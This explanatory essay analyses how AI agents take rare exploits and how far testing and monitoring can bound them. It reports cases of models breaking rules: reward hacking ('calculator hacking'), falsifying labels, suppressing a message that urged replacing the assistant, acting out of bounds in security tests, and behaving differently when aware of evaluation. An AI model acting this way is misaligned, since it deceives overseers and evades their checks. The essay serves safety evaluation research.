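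The third row is most relevant to hard maximization. OpenAI gave the models the hardest problems from a security benchmark and placed a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that was easier to break into but not an authorised target. Astra never attacked that system, although it solved only 1.3% of the problems legitimately. It therefore passed up a large gain in nearly every run, which a maximizer of the benchmark score would not have done.

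Astra's rate of zero could come from how it values its options rather than from a soft policy. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on planted targets like these, but did penalize cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks. If that training taught the model to value an unauthorised success less than an honest failure, even a hard maximizer would leave the planted target alone.

The planted target and AISI's simulation both give the agent security problems it struggles to solve and a tempting way around them, yet Astra went out of bounds in 0% of runs in one and 29.2% in the other. This difference is hard to explain if each model has a fixed readiness to break rules. Training may have covered one kind of shortcut better than the other, or Astra may have judged differently what was allowed in each test.

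How evaluators design the tests also affects the comparison. If a developer adjusts a test until the older model misbehaves, the next model will tend to look better even if it is no better behaved in general. OpenAI developed the planted-target test after the Hugging Face incident and chose the problems for their difficulty. This objection applies less to the coding comparison, where OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past use of its coding agent and had both models continue each of them. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73. (At Astra's rate, a million such tasks would still produce about 630.)

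Astra may also behave better because it notices tests more often. In the coding comparison, its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, against 2.8% for Sol. On tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement. The models could still have noticed the tests without writing it down.

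Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, was more cautious about its own results. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and the model expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. A critic on the forum LessWrong suggests in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* that some of the better behaviour may be a warning sign.

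### What happens when the gain changes

All these tests offered the agent a large gain, usually the difference between finishing a task and failing it. Even a soft policy can respond strongly to a gain that large, so the rates are almost no evidence of how agents would respond to a gain of 0.01, where hard and soft policies differ most.

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to varying the gain. It tested 23 models in 11 simulated settings. In one, an assistant that selected workplace chat messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. Across more than 600,000 samples, the study independently varied 12 features of the situation, including whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted, and whether the unsanctioned action would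 achieve its aim.

They estimated each feature's effect with a logistic regression, in which the effects add up on the scale of log odds:

log odds of unsanctioned action = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

Here b is a baseline for each model and setting, and each c is the effect of one feature. The odds formula has the same structure, with the log prior odds as the baseline and the gain divided by β as one of the effects. On the log-odds scale, a rise from 1% to 2% is about as large as a rise from 33% to 50%, since both roughly double the odds.

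The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict with people's goals, telling it not to act in ways people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. Whether the action would work did not have one of the largest effects. This is some evidence against hard maximization, because a system that maximized only the outcome would have little reason to break a rule when doing so would not help achieve it. But the models may not have realised that the action would fail.

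Järviniemi and colleagues compared features that should matter to an agent pursuing a goal, such as threats and oversight, with features that should not, such as irrelevant text or the date. Both groups explained behaviour about equally well, and the features that should matter didn't become more influential in more capable models. The most consistent trend was that more capable models responded more to goal conflicts, though individual models varied a lot. The researchers are less confident about these trends than about the results for individual models.

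The absolute rates in AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* mean little, because the first versions of the tests typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour and the researchers had to change them to provoke some. The paper acknowledges the criticism that researchers find such behaviour by deliberately searching for it. Measuring how the rate changes within the same test reduces this problem, and the researchers also made their adjustments on randomly chosen models and combinations of features.

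In this experiment, an action either worked or didn't, so the size of the gain didn't vary by degrees, nor did it in the other evaluations described here. Testing several sizes of gain would be a small change to the design. Suppose raising the reward for a forbidden shortcut by 0.2 points increased its use from 1% to 10% of runs. The log odds would rise by 2.4, which implies a β of about 0.083. The prior odds cancel out, so the experimenter wouldn't need to know them. A hard maximizer would instead switch from never taking the shortcut to always taking it once the reward passed some threshold.

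The calculation assumes that the model believes the offered points are real and values them in proportion to their number. The experimenter would also have to state the rule equally clearly each time, because in AISI's simulation changing only the wording changed the odds by more than this.

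## Whether randomness protects against rare exploits across millions of calls

Most of the rates in those evaluations come from a few hundred to tens of thousands of runs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that people query language models billions of times a day. At that scale, a soft policy that takes an exploit very rarely will still take it sometimes.

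### Ten exploits in ten million calls

If a system takes an exploit with probability p on each call, independently of the other calls, then over n calls:

- expected number of exploits = n·p
- chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each call has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an exploit, ten million independent calls produce ten exploits on average, and the chance of at least one is 99.995%. If the chance per call is one in a billion, the chance of at least one exploit is 1% over ten million calls and 63% over a billion.

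The expected number of failures is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. Angell and colleagues equate the two in a footnote about a system with a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million failure rate. That system would average one failure a day, but about 37% of days would have none.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates deployment failures by the same multiplication and describes independence as a first-order approximation. If copies of a model tend to fail together, the expected number of failures stays the same, but the chance of at least one drops because the failures cluster in fewer episodes.

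### Why low prior weight matters more than randomness

By the odds formula, the probability of a rare exploit is roughly its prior weight under the reference policy times exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the extra reward. The table shows the expected number of exploits in ten million calls if the prior weight is one in a billion.

| Extra reward | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
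| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.027 | 220 |
| 0.1 | 0.027 | 220 | nearly all 10 million |
| 1 | 220 | nearly all 10 million | nearly all 10 million |

Even a one-in-a-billion prior is therefore not low enough to prevent an exploit worth a full point, at any of these values of β. For each tenfold increase in calls, the gap must also be 2.3β smaller to keep the expected number of exploits the same.

Randomness adds nothing to this protection. In the earlier example, an unusual way to finish a task earns 0.01 more reward and starts at odds of 1,000 to 1 against.

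| Policy | Unusual choices in 10 million calls |
|---|---|
| Softmax with no reference, temperature 0.1 | 5.2 million |
| KL-regularized, β = 0.1 | 11,000 |
| The same, but always taking the likelier option | 0 |
| KL-regularized, β = 0.001 | 9.6 million |
| The same, but always taking the likelier option | 10 million |

The safest policy in the table is deterministic and always acts in the usual way. Reducing randomness, for example by lowering the temperature, strengthens whichever preference the policy already has.

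Angell and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in real models. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to get around the models' training. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, which did best, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Greedy decoding would have produced the same reply all 10,000 times, apart from rounding effects.

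A deterministic system still faces varied inputs. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. If millions of customers phrase things differently, some will use a wording that makes even a greedy system fail.

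### When a soft policy limits the damage

The best argument for soft policies is that fewer copies fail at once. Suppose a developer has two systems to choose from. One is a hard maximizer with a 0.1% chance of having learned to value a certain exploit. If it has, every copy takes the exploit on every call. The other is a soft policy that definitely takes the exploit, but only once in 1,000 calls on average.

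| Over 10 million calls | Hard maximizer | Soft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected exploits | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of at least one | 0.1% | practically 100% |
| Chance that every call goes wrong | 0.1% | practically 0 |

Whether the soft policy is better depends on how harm grows with the number of exploits. If harm is proportional to that number, the two policies are equally bad. If society can absorb 10,000 exploits but not 10 million, the soft policy is much better. If a single exploit does all the harm, the soft policy is 1,000 times as likely to cause it.

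A soft policy also gives the company more time to respond. Suppose a monitor catches 10% of exploits. Under any policy, an average of ten exploits occur up to and including the first one caught. At p = one in a million, a soft policy takes about ten million calls to produce those ten, whereas a hard maximizer produces them in its next ten opportunities. If the system handles ten million calls a day and the company needs an hour to shut it down, the soft policy adds 0.4 exploits in that hour and the hard maximizer adds about 417,000.

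A soft policy gives some warning if an exploit gradually becomes more valuable, for example because the model gets better at carrying it out. The exploit's share of choices rises from 1% to 50% as the reward gap grows by 4.6β. At β = 0.1, that is 0.46 of a point, which leaves room to notice the trend. At β = 0.001, it is 0.0046 of a point, and the change would look like a sudden jump.

These benefits require copies to fail independently, which agents that exchange messages, like those in the Hugging Face incident, may not do.

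### Rare random failures slip through tests

If a system fails each test with probability p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, for a system that passes all n tests. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, calculates that 29, 299 and 2,995 trials without a failure bound the failure rate below 10%, 1% and 0.1% respectively.

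Finding no exploits in testing is a weak guarantee for a widely used system. A million clean tests are still consistent with a failure rate of three in a million, or 30 exploits in ten million calls. To be 95% confident that the expected number of exploits is below one, a developer needs about three times as many clean tests as there will be calls.

Public test sets are much smaller. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests. If the prompts come in families of 25 similar ones, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. If the prompts don't resemble what users send, a clean result puts no upper bound on the failure rate in deployment.

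OpenAI has tried testing on a larger scale with realistic inputs by replaying past ChatGPT conversations and having a new model write the next reply. It reports in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that the predicted rates of bad behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but that the method could not measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only a 10% chance of appearing in a test of one million.

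The method can also underestimate more common exploits. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that it predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, when the real rate was 35.2. In this reward hack, a model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents the calculation as a search. Over ten million turns, the real rate would produce 3,520 cases instead of the predicted 170. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones.

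Tests may also miss some kinds of failure entirely. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes an upper bound on the total probability of these failures and checks it by repeatedly sampling from 4,961 coding sessions. No failure in that collection can be rarer than 1 in 4,961, so the experiment can't show how useful the bound is for one-in-a-million exploits.

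### Random and reproducible failures compared

Suppose a tester sees an agent take an exploit once. If the agent is deterministic, the tester can reproduce the exploit by rerunning the same input, look for the cause, and check a repair on that input with one more run. If the agent takes the exploit once in a million runs, the tester needs about 693,000 reruns for an even chance of seeing it again. The tester then needs about 3 million runs without the exploit to show that a repair has brought the rate below one in a million.

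A reproduced failure is also much stronger evidence than a clean record. Kaur considers whether a model can produce a given harmful output at all. If the test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model can produce it by 100. A clean record barely changes those odds when the failure is rare.

Determinism makes a failure easier to study and repair once somebody has found it, but doesn't make it easier to find when the trigger is a rare input. If one input in a million makes a deterministic agent fail every time, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen inputs will miss the failure 99.9% of the time, exactly as often as it would miss a random failure with the same overall rate.

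### Forecasting the worst query from a small test

A soft policy does have one advantage in testing, which is that evaluators can measure how close it came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict failures at a scale they haven't tested. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test query, find the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's reply shows the bad behaviour. This can be tiny even when every sampled reply is safe.
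2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that exceed it. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts such a line for many distributions.
4. Extend the line to find the score that one query in n will exceed, where n is the number of queries in deployment.

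On this line, where one query in n has an elicitation probability above p, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, so the factor is two thirds. The line then predicts an exponent of 2.67 for one query in 10,000, which is a probability of 0.2%. The predicted probability is 1.7% for one query in 100,000 and 6.5% for one in a million. A test with no failures can therefore be used to predict that a rarer query will fail fairly often.

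To get the total risk, Jones and colleagues combine the elicitation probabilities of all n queries:

chance of at least one bad output = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This total can be high even if no single query has a high probability of producing the behaviour.

They tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, while those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores were too low in 72%. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about power-seeking and self-preservation, where its forecasts of the highest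 probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

These experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 tests to a billion calls requires six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but they assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones and that the line stays straight.

Later results give reason to doubt this. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and predicted the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

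Jones and colleagues explain that the forecast can fail badly if deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test lacks, because the ten highest test scores then reflect only the common kinds. They generated their queries for each substance from a single instruction, so their test and deployment sets were probably more alike than they would be in real use. A small test is likely to miss an exploit that appears only when an agent happens to find, say, an unlocked credentials file.

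Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it, the training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut the error by a factor of 3.2. A model could in principle learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply. They checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model for this and found no leaks after training, compared with 388 before.

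### Measuring rare outputs with an unsafe copy

Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful reply takes a huge number of samples. Angell and colleagues supply a cheaper estimate through importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model by shifting its internal activations toward compliance, sample replies from the copy, and weight each harmful reply by

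(probability under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe copy)

For example, suppose the original gives harmful replies with a total probability of 1 in 10,000, and the copy gives the same replies 10% of the time, in the same proportions. About 50 of 500 samples from the copy will be harmful, and each counts as 0.001 of a harmful reply. The average over all 500 is then about 1 in 10,000, which matches the original's rate. 500 samples from the original would usually include no harmful replies.

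In their experiments, this matched ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They then estimated the risks for 30% of their reworded requests and used them to predict the highest risk among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but this test is much easier than forecasting from thousands of queries to billions, because the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first and contained rewordings of the same 309 requests.

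The method needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm, and Angell and colleagues tried it only on single replies from models that don't reason first. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid using the unsafe copy. They sample only from the original model and keep shifting samples to unfinished replies that seem to be heading toward the rare event.

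### Irreversible harm

If an exploit causes irreversible harm, even early detection comes too late to undo it, so the chance of even one exploit matters more than how slowly exploits accumulate. To keep that chance below 1% over a billion calls, the per-call probability p must be below about one in 100 billion. No feasible amount of ordinary testing can establish that p is this low. *R-BED* adds that a small expected value does not make irreversible harm acceptable.

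Other safeguards can reduce the chance that an exploit leads to harm. If containment stops 999 exploits in 1,000, a policy whose exploit probability p is one in a million per call causes harm once in a billion calls. But two safeguards may fail for the same reason, in which case the second might add nothing. If each fails once in 1,000 times and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times. *R-BED* points out that without evidence of independence, the joint rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000.

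### Many decisions within one run

For an agent, n should count the decisions at which it could take an exploit. If the agent makes 1,000 such decisions per run, and the probability p of taking an exploit is one in a million at each, about 0.1% of runs contain an exploit. Ten million runs would contain about 10,000 exploits.

Softness protects better against exploits that need several unlikely steps, provided that a failed step sends the agent back to the start. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, model an agent that must complete k steps in order within B attempts, with probability p of success at each attempt. When p is small, the chance of completing all of them is approximately

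- B·p^k if every failure erases all progress
- (B·p)^k/k! if the agent keeps its progress

With four steps, 100 attempts and p at 1 in 1,000, the chance of completing all four steps is about 1 in 10 billion if progress is lost and 4 in a million if it is kept. Agents can keep progress by saving files or by reusing an earlier agent's accounts, as some did in AISI's security tests.

A clean test record is therefore weaker evidence of safety for agents with memory. Suppose evaluators test each of the four steps ten times and see no success. Under Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' assumptions, they can be 97.5% confident that the chance of completing all four is at most 1%. This bound holds for up to 169 attempts if failures erase progress, but for only 10 if they don't.

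Both formulas treat the steps as independent. If an agent believes it is in a simulation in 1 run out of 1,000, and takes every step whenever it believes this, it completes the whole sequence in 1 run out of 1,000, however many steps there are.

### When training reinforces a rare success

A rare exploit can become common if training rewards it. A training run that samples ten million replies will include a one-in-a-million exploit about ten times.

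Suppose that, in the idealized model of policy-gradient training with a learning rate of 1, the exploit earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. An exploit that starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 510 updates to reach 50%, while one that starts at 1 in a million takes about 500,000. A low starting probability therefore greatly slows the exploit's rise, even with GRPO's larger updates.

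Training on selected successes can spread an exploit much faster. Suppose a task is so hard that honest work succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and the exploit succeeds once in a million. If the developer trains the next model to imitate only the successful attempts, about one in eleven training examples will show the exploit, compared with one in a million of the original attempts. A deterministic policy that avoided the exploit would have produced no such examples.

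The same selection makes the exploit easier to catch if a developer reviews the successes. Ten million attempts at this task would yield only about 110, so the developer could read them all before training on any.
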